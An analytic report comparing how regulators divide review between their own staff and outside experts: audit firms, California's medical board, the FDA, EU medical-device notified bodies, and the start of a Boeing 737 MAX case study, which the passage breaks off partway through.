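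Firms also send some audit work to service centres abroad. Inspectors paid special attention to this work at Deloitte in 2025. So far the staff shortage has not caused an obvious decline in inspection results, which improved at all six of the largest firms between 2023 and 2025. But those results are a poor measure of how tired or rushed the auditors were, and Kramer's doubts apply to them too.

A shortage of firms is harder to fix than a shortage of staff. The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value. A multinational bank needs an auditor with specialists in many countries, so it may have only four candidates. A bank audited by KPMG might have Deloitte running part of its internal audit and an accounting system designed by EY. To replace KPMG, Deloitte or EY would have to give up that work, and might still be unable to audit the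 results of what it had already done. That leaves PwC, which may already audit the bank's main rival.

When a bank has few audit firms to choose from, it cannot easily replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, which should make the auditor braver. But directors who are unhappy with careless work cannot easily dismiss the auditor either. Rules that force companies to change auditors regularly would not create more candidates, so the same few firms would take turns.

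Smaller firms could take on more large clients, but their inspection results are worse. About a third of the inspected audits at BDO and Grant Thornton were deficient in 2025, roughly four times the Big Four's rate. At eight other American firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, the rate in 2024 was 52 per cent, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*. Smaller firms have different clients from the Big Four, so the gap does not show how well they would audit a large bank. Still, directors who read the inspection reports have a reason to stay with the Big Four, and smaller firms then get little chance to gain experience with large clients.

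The regulator's most severe penalty, closing a firm, is also less of a deterrent. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, the five largest firms became four. If those four were equal in size and one closed today, companies worth a fifth of the stock market would need a new auditor, and each remaining firm would have to grow by a third. A regulator would hesitate to cause that, even after serious misconduct, and the firms can work this out. Fines and bans on individual partners are more believable threats because the regulator can impose them without leaving companies unaudited.

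## Professional licensing: staff screening and outside experts

The outside doctors who advise the Medical Board of California read only the files sent to them, whereas an external auditor can ask to see any of a company's books. The board's results therefore depend heavily on which complaints its staff close. The board publishes figures for each step, and an independent monitor has examined some of the files.

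### Where complaints stop

The Medical Board of California's complaint unit dealt with 8,789 complaints about doctors in the year to June 2025, according to the board's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025). It closed 7,584 of them (86 per cent), sent 193 for a possible fine and referred 1,012 (12 per cent) for investigation. Investigators finished 1,156 cases that year, and 445 went to the Attorney General's office, whose lawyers prepared most of the year's 239 formal accusations. Many of these cases began in earlier years, so the figures only approximate what happens to a typical complaint.

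The board could not act on about 35 per cent of the closed complaints because, for example, they were duplicates or outside its authority. In another 19 per cent, the complainant did not reply to the board. Staff recorded "no violation" for 20 per cent and "insufficient evidence" for 21 per cent. These categories do not show how many of the files a doctor read.

A serious complaint can end if the patient doesn't reply, because the board usually needs the patient's consent to obtain medical records. It can subpoena the records instead, but does so only in some cases.

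State law requires a doctor with relevant expertise to review most quality-of-care complaints before they go to investigators. The board must ask for the patient's records, the accused doctor's reply, and any expert testimony or literature the doctor wants to add. According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog (2023), the board's president acknowledged that year that this process favoured the doctor. The group also objected that the board closed most public complaints about deaths and serious injuries without speaking to the patient or family.

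Since January 2025, a new liaison unit at the Medical Board of California has offered interviews to people who complain about the quality of care. By June 2026 it had invited 2,051 people and interviewed 1,331, according to the board's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026). The interviews give the medical consultant evidence that the records may lack, but these figures do not show whether the interviews changed any decisions.

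The unit referred 21 per cent of complaints to investigators in 2018/19, but only 12 per cent in 2024/25. Part of the fall may be because a special project that traced deaths through death certificates had sent investigators extra cases. If staff also became stricter about what they forwarded, they may now be closing a larger number of serious cases.

### The backlog in the complaint unit

The Medical Board of California gives these times for the year to June 2026:

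| Step | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint unit, including the medical consultant | 162 | 43 |
| State investigators | 549 | 536 |
| Attorney General's office, until it files charges | 99 | 84 |
| From charges to final outcome | 349 | 314 |

Cases that went through the whole process took an average of 3.1 years. The complaint unit's average is far above its median because it closes many complaints within weeks but keeps others much longer. Quality-of-care complaints are among the slowest because staff have to collect records and find a suitable consultant.

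Complaints rose by 24 per cent that year, to about 12,000, and the number waiting in the complaint unit rose by 72 per cent, to 8,113. By these figures, the unit finished about 8,700 complaints, roughly as many as the year before, so almost all of the increase went into the backlog. More than 2,100 of the waiting complaints were at least a year old.

Over the same period, the average investigation of gross negligence or incompetence shortened from 632 days in 2021/22 to 450 in 2025/26. The state's investigators had been very short of staff, but they cut their vacancies from 26 to 12 in the year to February 2026, according to the Health Quality Investigation Unit's *Update to the Medical Board of California* (2026). Waits have therefore grown most at the in-house screen, where more outside experts would help only with files that are ready for a doctor to read.

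### An audit of closed complaints

A 2021 law required an independent monitor to examine how the board handles complaints. The consulting firm Alexan RPM did the work. Its *Enforcement Monitor Final Report* (2023) examines complaints of negligence causing death or serious injury that the board had closed without a field investigation. The board closed 2,362 such complaints over six years, all because there was no violation or not enough evidence.

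The monitor drew a random sample of 37 files, but the board could produce only 19 because it had destroyed the others under its retention rules. In all 19, staff had followed the procedures for obtaining records, asking the accused doctor for a statement, and choosing a consultant. Two consultants had asked for a colleague in a more suitable specialty to read the file, as the board's policy requires.

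This is weak evidence that the closures were right. Even if the 19 files were a fair sample, up to about 15 per cent of all such closures, or roughly 350 complaints, could have involved a procedural error, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The surviving files were also probably not typical, since the board kept some "no violation" files for only one year but kept files with insufficient evidence for five.

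More importantly, the monitor was an accountant and checked only whether a consultant had given an opinion, not whether it was medically sound. Having other doctors re-read 200 closed files to look for unsound opinions would cost $200,000, assuming five hours per file and the $200 an hour that the board was paying trained experts in 2023. By comparison, the board spends about $78 million a year. It would also have to keep the files for longer, as the monitor recommended.

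### The expert and the prosecutor

Once investigators have gathered the evidence, a second practising doctor, the *expert reviewer*, judges how far the care departed from the accepted standard. If the expert finds no serious departure, the case normally closes. Otherwise, the expert's opinion becomes the main evidence against the doctor under investigation, and the expert may have to defend it at a hearing.

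Prosecutors then assess whether the case is strong enough to prosecute. They rejected or returned for more work 5 per cent of the cases they received in 2017/18 and 35 per cent in 2021/22. Alexan RPM examined 50 of these cases and found that some experts had the wrong specialty, had read incomplete records or had contradicted themselves. Sometimes two experts disagreed on an important point. Other cases lacked certified records or interviews with essential witnesses.

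The monitor blamed much of the increase on the end of a programme in which prosecutors and investigators had worked together. After it ended in December 2018, prosecutors stopped talking directly to investigators because they regarded only the board as their client. They explained each rejection in a letter to the board, but the board did not pass the letters on, so investigators could keep making the same mistakes without learning why their cases had failed.

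The timing supports this explanation, although high turnover among investigators and the shortage of experts probably contributed. The earlier rejection rate may also have been too low, because prosecutors may have been reluctant to reject cases they had helped build. Part of the increase could therefore reflect more independent review. Of the 50 cases, 20 still ended in discipline, which suggests that many had merit despite their faults.

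Investigators, who had their own doubts about the prosecutors, gave the monitor details of 16 cases whose outcomes they thought were wrong. Nine ended without charges, and the other seven ended in settlements with penalties the investigators considered too light. The monitor lacked the legal expertise to judge these cases and recommended that independent lawyers and doctors do so. In May 2025, the two sides were still working out how to cooperate, according to the Medical Board of California (2025).

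### Shortages in particular specialties

In December 2022 the board's database listed 1,012 medical experts, but only 556 were available, according to Alexan RPM's *Enforcement Monitor Initial Report* (2023). Of those 556, 229 first needed their contracts sorted out, which took about a week. Most of the unavailable experts were inactive, and some needed further guidance or were the subject of a complaint themselves.

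The total also hid large differences between specialties. Eleven of the 32 specialties had four or fewer available experts. The following table compares the monitor's figures with the number of certified doctors in California and the malpractice settlements reported to the board in 2024/25:

| Specialty | Certified doctors | Malpractice settlements | Available experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 26,569 | 23 | 122 |
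| Psychiatry | 10,760 | 3 | 51 |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 3,788 | 28 | 13 |
| Neurological surgery | 761 | 14 | 8 |
| Cardiology | 4,385 | 9 | 0 |

Settlements are an imperfect measure of the need for experts, and the counts come from different years. Still, the figures suggest that neurosurgeons are not especially unwilling to help. About 1 per cent of them were available as experts, twice the share among specialists in internal medicine. But a small specialty with many lawsuits needs a much larger share of its members to volunteer. Cardiology, by contrast, had thousands of doctors to draw on and no active experts.

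At that time, 41 cases had been waiting an average of 35 days for an expert. This is short compared with an investigation of more than a year and a half, but the cases were still waiting, and finding a rare specialist could take months. The board also has a legal deadline for filing charges, so an investigation may close because no expert was available in time.

#### Higher pay

The monitor reported that the board paid experts $150 an hour, or $200 if they had completed its training, while doctors could earn $500 to $800 for similar work in court cases. The medical consultants who read complaints at the start receive $75. The expert rate had barely changed in a decade. The Medical Board of California's *Expert Reviewer Reimbursement Rate* (2013) had already proposed $200 for most specialties and $300 for neurosurgery.

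Alexan RPM first described low pay as a major obstacle to recruitment, but its final report concluded that pay contributed to the problem and was probably not the main cause. Doctors also disliked fitting testimony around demanding jobs. The monitor could not estimate how many more experts a higher rate would attract.

Higher pay might still be affordable. If the board needed 700 expert reviews a year at 15 hours each, raising the rate from $200 to $600 an hour would cost an extra $4.2 million a year, or about $27 for each of the state's 155,000 licensed doctors. The board proposed higher pay for 2025–26 in orthopaedic surgery, pain medicine and neurosurgery only, according to an AI-written meeting summary from Citizen Portal. This would be a useful test if the board compared recruitment in those specialties with recruitment in others that are short of experts.

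#### More recruitment and wider eligibility

In late 2022, the board emailed licensed doctors who had no complaints or discipline on record and received about 200 applications to become experts. The Medical Board of California (2025) reported that its database had 860 active experts by November 2025. The figure for December 2022 was 617, though the board may not have counted them in the same way. The growth is encouraging, but the new experts may not be in the specialties the board lacks. In mid-2026 it was still advertising its most urgent needs by specialty.

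When the database has nobody suitable, staff search elsewhere, for example by asking doctors they already work with to suggest colleagues. They filled about 5 to 7 per cent of expert assignments this way. Staff can find people quickly through personal recommendations, but in a small specialty the recommended expert is more likely to know the doctor under investigation.

The board could also accept experts from outside California. It requires its experts to live and practise full-time in the state, which excludes about 28,000 doctors who hold a current Californian licence but have an address elsewhere. These doctors would be less likely to know the accused doctor, though they might be less willing to travel to a hearing and less familiar with local practice.

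Accepting experts from a neighbouring specialty is riskier. An orthopaedic surgeon who mainly treats knees may be available sooner than one who treats shoulders, but prosecutors may reject that surgeon's opinion in a shoulder case, which would delay the case by more time than the board had saved.

#### Compulsory service

The monitor suggested that, if the shortage persisted, California should consider making expert service a condition of holding a medical licence. Three doctors it interviewed did not object, but they had all taken part in the expert programme, so they were not typical. A requirement would add reviewers in every specialty, including those with few volunteers. But doctors who resented the work might write careless opinions, and each opinion has to withstand a prosecutor's scrutiny and cross-examination.

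### The General Medical Council

The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors in the United Kingdom, also closes most complaints at initial triage. When its staff are unsure, they can make *provisional enquiries*, such as obtaining medical records or asking an independent doctor for a brief opinion, before deciding whether to open a full investigation. These enquiries use some specialist time on doubtful cases that staff might otherwise close.

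After a full investigation, two *case examiners* on the GMC's staff, one a doctor and the other a lay person, decide whether to close the case, issue a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor under investigation or send the case to a hearing. In cases about clinical care, they usually have a report from an outside expert on whether the treatment fell below the expected standard or seriously below it. If the examiners disagree, a committee decides, so neither can close a case alone. In California, one consultant's opinion can be enough to close a case.

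The UK's General Medical Council has kept hearings separate from investigations since 2012, when it set up the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service. The tribunal makes its own decision, whereas California's medical board can overrule the judge who heard the case. Alexan RPM describes one case in which the judge recommended dismissing the charges and the board put the doctor on probation. A separate tribunal protects doctors from a regulator that wants to win its own cases, but it also means the regulator can't correct a lenient decision itself.

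British tribunals decide whether the facts are more likely true than not, a lower standard of proof than California's. According to the Medical Board of California's *2026 Sunset Report Legislative Proposals* (2026), 52 of the 67 medical boards in the United States and its territories use this lower standard for at least some violations. The board's staff want to ask the legislature again to adopt it. The change would make cases easier to prove, but would not reopen complaints that staff had closed for lack of records.

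People who disagree with a GMC decision to close a case can ask for a review, normally within two years. They need to show that the decision was materially flawed or that there is important new information. A review can correct some mistaken closures, but only when a patient or relative knows enough to challenge them. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's health regulators, has also checked samples of closed cases. Like the Californian audit, such checks are better at finding poor procedure than mistaken medical opinions.

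### Trainee ratings and board examinations

American doctors go through a two-stage review before they become certified specialists. During *residency*, the supervised hospital training that follows medical school, senior doctors rate their own trainees. A specialty board independent of the hospital then sets an examination. In internal medicine, candidates can take the examination only after their programme confirms that they are competent.

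In a *JAMA* study, Hauer and colleagues (2016) compared the two stages using ratings of more than 21,000 internal medicine residents from 2013–14 and the examination results of the 6,260 who later took the test. Residents who failed had received lower average ratings for medical knowledge than those who passed, so the programmes' ratings partly reflected the difference.

However, the programmes had rarely rated residents' medical knowledge as deficient. Only 26 final-year residents had received that rating, and 12 of them failed the examination. The rating was a serious warning, since nearly half of those who received it failed, compared with about 10 per cent of all candidates. But of the 618 residents who failed, only about one in 50 had been given that warning.

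Supervisors may hesitate to give a damaging rating to someone they have worked with for three years, and a failing trainee reflects badly on the programme. The comparison may also make the programmes look worse than they are, because programmes can hold back their weakest residents before the examination. The ratings were also not designed to predict a test score.

The examination tests doctors from every hospital by the same standard on their knowledge and their reasoning about written cases. Supervisors can see whether a resident listens to patients, admits mistakes and hands over work safely. In *Performance during Internal Medicine Residency Training and Subsequent Disciplinary Action by State Licensing Boards* (2008), Papadakis and colleagues found that residents with low ratings for professionalism were more likely to face discipline later, while those with high examination scores were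 less likely to. The examination can reveal poor knowledge that the programme overlooked, but it is unlikely to reveal that a resident who knows the right treatment is dishonest with patients.

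## Medicines and medical devices: agency staff, advisory committees and private reviewers

Regulators of medicines and medical devices also divide the work between their own staff and outsiders, but not always in the same order. In the United States, FDA staff examine a new drug first and may then ask a committee of outside scientists for advice. For some simple medical devices, a private reviewer examines the device first and the FDA then decides. In the European Union, private reviewers make the decision themselves, based on evidence the manufacturer has assembled.

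When an authority has too few reviewers, it can make products wait, accept a less thorough or less independent review, or allow products onto the market based on an earlier review. Europe has tried all three since it tightened the rules for its private reviewers in 2017 and then found it had too few.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends its trial results to the FDA, whose staff analyse them. For some drugs, the FDA then holds a public meeting where an advisory committee hears the evidence and votes on a question such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA decides whether to hold a meeting, writes the question and appoints most of the committee's members.

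Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings about drugs between 2010 and 2021. They could compare a vote with the FDA's later decision in 298 of them, and the agency acted as the majority advised in 262, or 88 per cent. Earlier studies they cite found less agreement, 72 per cent for new drugs between 1997 and 2006 and 78 per cent between 2008 and 2015.

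Whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers depends on how long one waits before counting. For votes on new drugs, the disagreements were:

| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

(The right-hand column leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug.) The FDA looks more cautious than its advisory committees after one year, but more permissive after several. Much of the change comes from companies returning with new evidence, so an approval two years after a negative vote may not overrule the committee. Among the drugs the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

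The FDA seldom showed the new evidence to the committee, though. It held a second vote on only eight drugs. Committees had opposed six of these in the first vote and supported all six in the second. That suggests advisers often change their minds when the evidence improves, although the agency may have gone back to them mainly when it had a strong case. Some approvals clearly went against the advice. Committees wanted to wait for further trial results on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results were available.

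A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the committees influence the FDA's decisions. As Daval and colleagues point out, the advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may arrange the meeting to favour the answer it wants. It has some room to do this because it can appoint temporary members for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that they made up half of the members at 88 meetings in that period. The FDA's decisions matched the temporary members' recommendations 87.5 per cent of the time and the permanent members' 80.7 per cent. Chance could easily explain the gap, as could the temporary members' better knowledge of the disease in question.

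### Waivers for advisers with conflicts

If an adviser has a financial stake in the outcome, the FDA can exclude that person or grant a waiver. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. Waivers had become less frequent by then, and researchers linked the fall after 2008 to the cap, according to a March 2026 GAO report. Waivers remained uncommon after the cap ended, and in each year from 2015 to 2024 no more than about 4 per cent of meeting participants had one.

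GAO examined 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent members 496 invitations. Conflicts kept members away 15 times, and the agency granted one waiver, to a member with shares in two competing firms. It also let members take part seven times despite a relationship that might make them appear partial. The waiver and the seven permissions covered less than 2 per cent of invitations. In GAO's 2008 study, which looked at a different set of committees, 16 per cent of participants needed a formal decision.

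These figures support the consumer groups who told the FDA in 2007 that it could find experts without conflicts. But they cover only people the agency invited, and it may not have asked leading specialists with obvious industry ties. They also don't show whether the people it invited knew less than those it left out. The need for waivers varies by field, as does California's shortage of medical experts. The cancer drugs committee received 24 waivers between June 2018 and September 2024, while nine of the FDA's other drug committees received none. Some of the difference is because the cancer committee meets more often than most.

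The FDA can let a guest speaker with a conflict of interest take part without a formal waiver if the speaker discloses the conflict. Outsiders cannot easily check how the agency decides who has a conflict. It withdrew its published guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance.

### Fewer meetings

The FDA has increasingly made decisions without consulting its advisory committees. Drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010, but only 6 per cent in 2021.

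The decline in advisory meetings resumed after a partial recovery. The FDA held 38 across all its products in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. McKenzie's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (2026) reports an investment bank's count of seven committee recommendations in 2025. The agency went against three, approving two drugs that advisers opposed and rejecting one they supported. The bank put the rate of such departures at 16 per cent for 2020 to 2024. If that were still the true rate, three or more departures in seven would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so one year's figures don't establish a change of attitude.

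A lack of experts does not seem to be the main reason for the decline. George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, told KFF Health News in 2025 that committees would be more useful on questions that affect many companies, such as how to measure whether a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy works. A good answer to such a question could improve a dozen trials, but it would not reveal a mistake in the staff's analysis of a particular drug. Richard Pazdur, a former head of the centre, argued that public meetings matter most when politicians may be influencing decisions.

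The FDA has also convened "expert panels", which its officials say fall outside the law on advisory committees. Legal scholars dispute this and argue that the law requires regular committee meetings on new drugs, according to RAPS's *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate*. Advisory committees restarted in spring 2026 after a nine-month gap, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. In September, a device panel voted in favour of Galleri, a blood test for many cancers, BioWorld reported.

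An agency that can choose when to consult an advisory committee has the least reason to do so when it expects the committee to disagree. The agreement rate could therefore stay near 88 per cent, or even rise, while committees review fewer and fewer of the doubtful drugs. Anyone using that rate to judge the system would also need to know which drugs never went to a committee.

### Private reviewers for simple devices

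Most new medical devices that need FDA review go through *510(k)*, a less demanding process than the one for drugs, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Only 10 to 15 per cent of these applications contained any clinical data, according to *Left to Their Own Devices*, a critical 2010 account of the system. In 2006 the average 510(k) review took 54 days, compared with 283 for the full approval process that the riskiest devices go through.

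The number of applications still strained the agency because it had too few reviewers on its own staff. In 1997 Congress let manufacturers send applications for some devices to an accredited private organisation, which reviews them and recommends a decision. The FDA then has 30 days to decide. *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* explains that the aim was to free staff for more complex work. Congress therefore excluded the highest-risk devices, devices with no existing equivalent, permanent implants, and anything that sustains or supports life.

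Those exclusions limit the damage a poor private review can do. They also limit the savings, because FDA staff could probably review the simplest devices fastest.

The savings depend on how often the agency repeats the work. Suppose an FDA review takes 40 hours and checking a private one takes 8. If the FDA has to redo a quarter of the private reviews from the beginning, it spends 18 hours per device on average and saves 22. If it redoes 80 per cent, it saves nothing, and the manufacturer has paid for a review that made no difference. In 2017 the FDA agreed with the industry to work towards ending the routine repetition of private reviews.

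Ending the FDA's repeat reviews altogether would be risky, because the manufacturer chooses and pays the private reviewer, as Gujarat's factories used to choose their pollution auditors. Repeating a random tenth of the reviews would be a reasonable compromise. In the same example, the FDA would spend 12 hours per device, saving 28 of a possible 32 hours, and every reviewer would know that the FDA might check any file.

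The FDA's formal safeguards concentrate on the private review organisations. A 2012 law requires these organisations to renew their accreditation every three years, and a 2017 law required the agency to set out which types of device are eligible for private review. The agency has also paid attention to the organisations' training and quality. It can remove a consistently poor reviewer at renewal, but three years is a long time to wait if nobody has been checking individual files.

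The scheme also depends on manufacturers choosing to use it. In 2023 the FDA charged $19,870 for an ordinary 510(k) review and $4,967 for one from a small business, according to *Menstrual tampons and vaginal pessaries*, a guide to how the agency regulates such products. A company that uses a private reviewer pays that reviewer's fee instead. Companies are likely to do this only if it is faster or cheaper, so the scheme becomes less attractive whenever the FDA speeds up its own reviews. Private reviewers may also struggle to match the FDA's discounted fee for small companies.

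### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union relies on *notified bodies*, private organisations authorised by member states, to assess medical devices, rather than on an agency like the FDA. A company that wants to sell a new hip implant, for example, tests it, evaluates the clinical evidence, and records everything in a technical file. It then hires a notified body, which audits the company's quality system and examines the file. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate, and the company can put the CE mark on the implant and sell it throughout the EU. For most of the lowest-risk products, the company's own declaration is enough.

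The notified body relies mainly on the manufacturer's evidence, which it examines, and does not normally run its own trials. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the notified body. In the early 2010s, journalists sought approval for a fake hip implant and showed how a company might exploit this arrangement, and a French company was found to have sold breast implants filled with unapproved silicone. European authorities responded by tightening supervision, and the number of notified bodies fell from 75 to 58 over several years, according to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*.

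The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 went much further. It made every notified body apply for authorisation again under stricter rules, and it gave them more work. *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective* explains that this work includes assessing the clinical evaluation of each device under scrutiny, for which they need qualified experts. Devices certified under the old rules also needed new certificates. In terms of the capacity formula, the EU reduced the number of eligible reviewers and the number of cases each could handle while creating many more cases.

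Authorising notified bodies had become a bottleneck. Only 11 had authorisation by February 2020. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) cites data from December 2021 showing that authorising one took 842 days on average. The number of authorised bodies had reached 36 at the start of 2023, with 26 more applications in progress, and 52 by February 2026.

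The number of notified bodies is a rough guide to capacity, because they differ so much in size. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from their association, Team-NB, covers 41 of them. Two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each under the new rules, and 33 had issued fewer than 300. Losing one of the largest could reduce capacity more than authorising several new ones would increase it.

### The deadline that Europe could not meet

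Old certificates were due to expire by 26 May 2024 at the latest. In October 2022, notified bodies reported receiving 8,120 applications under the new rules and issuing 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 old certificates would expire between January 2023 and the deadline, and notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. Without certificates, manufacturers would have had to stop selling devices that hospitals used every day.

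Team-NB (2023), the notified bodies' association, wrote that it was already clear by the end of 2021 that notified bodies could not recertify everything in time. The group of national authorities that coordinates device regulation at first told manufacturers to apply sooner and did not acknowledge the bottleneck, according to *Medical device regulatory challenges in the UK are affecting innovation*. The group published a list of remedies in August 2022.

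Some of these remedies lowered the requirements slightly, for example by allowing partly remote audits and making it easier for notified bodies to hire qualified staff. The Commission also postponed the first full reassessment of the notified bodies to save time for them and their supervising authorities. The postponement was understandable, but it weakened supervision of the notified bodies when they were under the most pressure to hurry.

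The main remedy was Regulation 2023/607, which the EU adopted in March 2023, about ten weeks after the Commission proposed it. It moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices, including most implants, and to the end of 2028 for the rest. Manufacturers qualified only if they applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and signed a contract by 26 September. The device also had to be safe and could not change significantly in design or purpose.

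Europe therefore kept its stricter standard but let older devices stay on sale without meeting it for up to four and a half more years. These devices had already had an outside review, so patients were not relying on the manufacturer's word alone. Under the European AI code, people might have only the developer's word when the developer finds no qualified evaluator. But the earlier device reviews followed rules that the EU had just judged too weak. Giving the riskiest devices the earlier deadline was sensible because it directed scarce reviewers to the cases where missing a problem would do the most harm.

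New devices did not benefit and had to wait for a certificate under the new rules, in the same queue as thousands of older products. A shortage can therefore delay a better implant without harming a company whose older one is already on the market.

### Too few reviewers, or poor applications

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives running totals of applications and certificates for the Commission:

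| Date | Applications | Certificates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 6,130 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 12,247 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 17,540 |
| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 15,600 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 14,888 |

The difference is larger than the true backlog because applications include those that notified bodies refused or manufacturers withdrew, and about 9,700 requests to change an existing certificate. One application can also lead to several certificates, and only a little over half of the certificates were first-time ones. The total number of applications appears to fall because a few notified bodies changed how they count.

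Even so, notified bodies issued 7,000 certificates in the year to October 2025, up from about 3,600 in the year to October 2023. The extension helped by spreading out the work, but its conditions also caused a rush. Applications rose by more than 5,500 between February and June 2024, as the application deadline passed, which was the largest increase between any two surveys.

Notified bodies attribute much of the delay to manufacturers. In February 2026, only 14 of the 52 said that more than half of the applications they received were complete on arrival. Of the 39 that had issued certificates covering both a product and a quality system, 92 per cent usually took more than a year from signing the contract to do so. Lack of staff accounted for only 30 of the 524 reasons notified bodies gave for refusing applications, compared with 131 for incomplete applications.

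The notified bodies are describing their own performance and have an interest in blaming their clients. The refusal figures would also exclude any manufacturer that never applied because it heard informally that a notified body was full. But both explanations can be true. Incomplete files take more of the reviewer's time, and new rules that few people understand produce incomplete files. Better guidance for manufacturers may increase capacity as much as hiring more reviewers would.

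By the end of 2025, the shortage of places at notified bodies seemed to have eased. According to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 48 of the 52 bodies were accepting new clients. But many manufacturers were using the extra time from the extension to delay sending their technical files. The same number of bodies said that manufacturers were asking for such postponements, and nearly all of these said the delays disrupted their schedules.

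That could bring the shortage back, because late files leave reviewers idle now and overloaded later. Some notified bodies are also shrinking. Team-NB reported the first fall in its members' staff in more than ten years, with 8 per cent fewer employees and 21 per cent fewer contractors assessing devices. The Austrian institute's survey, which covers all the notified bodies but only the second half of 2025, shows a fall in the number of contractors but little change in total assessment staff.

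If the whole difference of 14,888 in the table were outstanding work, finishing it at 7,000 certificates a year would take until about spring 2028, after the deadline for the riskiest devices. The real backlog is smaller, but renewals and new products will use some of the capacity. A second extension is possible, and manufacturers who expect one have less reason to hurry.

The rules also allow notified bodies to issue certificates with conditions, for example restricting a device to certain patients until the manufacturer provides more data. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* found that they seldom do this for high-risk devices, and that practice varies widely between them. Conditions would let some patients benefit sooner from a promising device, provided someone checked that the manufacturer met them.

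### Fewer outside reviews by design

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to reduce review permanently. Some reusable surgical instruments, software, and accessories to active implants would move into lower risk classes, and devices moved into the lowest class would no longer need a notified body, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). Certificates, which now last at most five years, would generally have no expiry date. Notified bodies would still review devices periodically, but they would audit manufacturers every two years and could routinely do so remotely, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*.

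*EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk* (Yeo, 2026) reported that notified bodies warned the changes would increase the risk to public health. Notified bodies also have a financial interest in opposing the changes, because they would lose business. Manufacturers have the opposite interest. According to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, a study for the Commission found that more than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules.

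Most notified bodies are looking for clients, so a shortage of reviewers is a weaker argument for these changes than it would have been in 2022. The better argument is that some reviews cost more than they are worth. For example, a five-yearly renewal review of a scalpel handle that has not changed in decades is unlikely to reveal much. Software is harder to judge, because a small update can change how it behaves, and a wrongly classified product might never reach an outside reviewer.

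The European Parliament's health committee backed an amended version on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants notified bodies to make more use of earlier assessments and audits, including those from other countries, instead of asking for new documents. This would save time, but would also carry one reviewer's mistake into the next review. The full Parliament expects to vote at its 14 to 17 December session and would then negotiate the final text with the member states.

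## Three case reports: aircraft certification, breast implants and high-risk pathogen research

Accident inquiries and court cases can show how a serious problem gets past two reviews, usually in more detail than experiments or inspection statistics can. Investigators with legal powers can obtain internal emails and test results, and trace who knew about a flaw, whom they told and why nobody acted.

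A case report can't show how often such failures happen, though. If one regulator approved a dangerous product once in every 20 approvals and another once in every 20,000, the inquiries into their failures could read almost identically. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make an early warning look clearer than it was at the time.

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner and a French brand of breast implant both harmed people after passing two reviews. In the third case, the American system for reviewing research on dangerous viruses, government auditors criticised how officials chose proposals for a second review but did not identify any resulting harm.

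### Boeing and the FAA

Airlines cannot fly a new type of airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they must act for the FAA when they approve a design. The FAA used to appoint them individually. Since 2009 Boeing has chosen and managed its own, in a unit of about 1,500 people. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised the unit while Boeing developed the 737 MAX.

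The first-stage reviewers worked for Boeing but used the FAA's authority. The FAA decided which approvals to keep for itself, usually those that seemed new or risky, and relied on Boeing's unit for the rest.

The MAX was the twelfth model derived from the original 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Its new flight-control software, MCAS, relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

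Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and gave it much more control over the tail. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the safety assessment that covered MCAS, but later delegated it to Boeing's unit.

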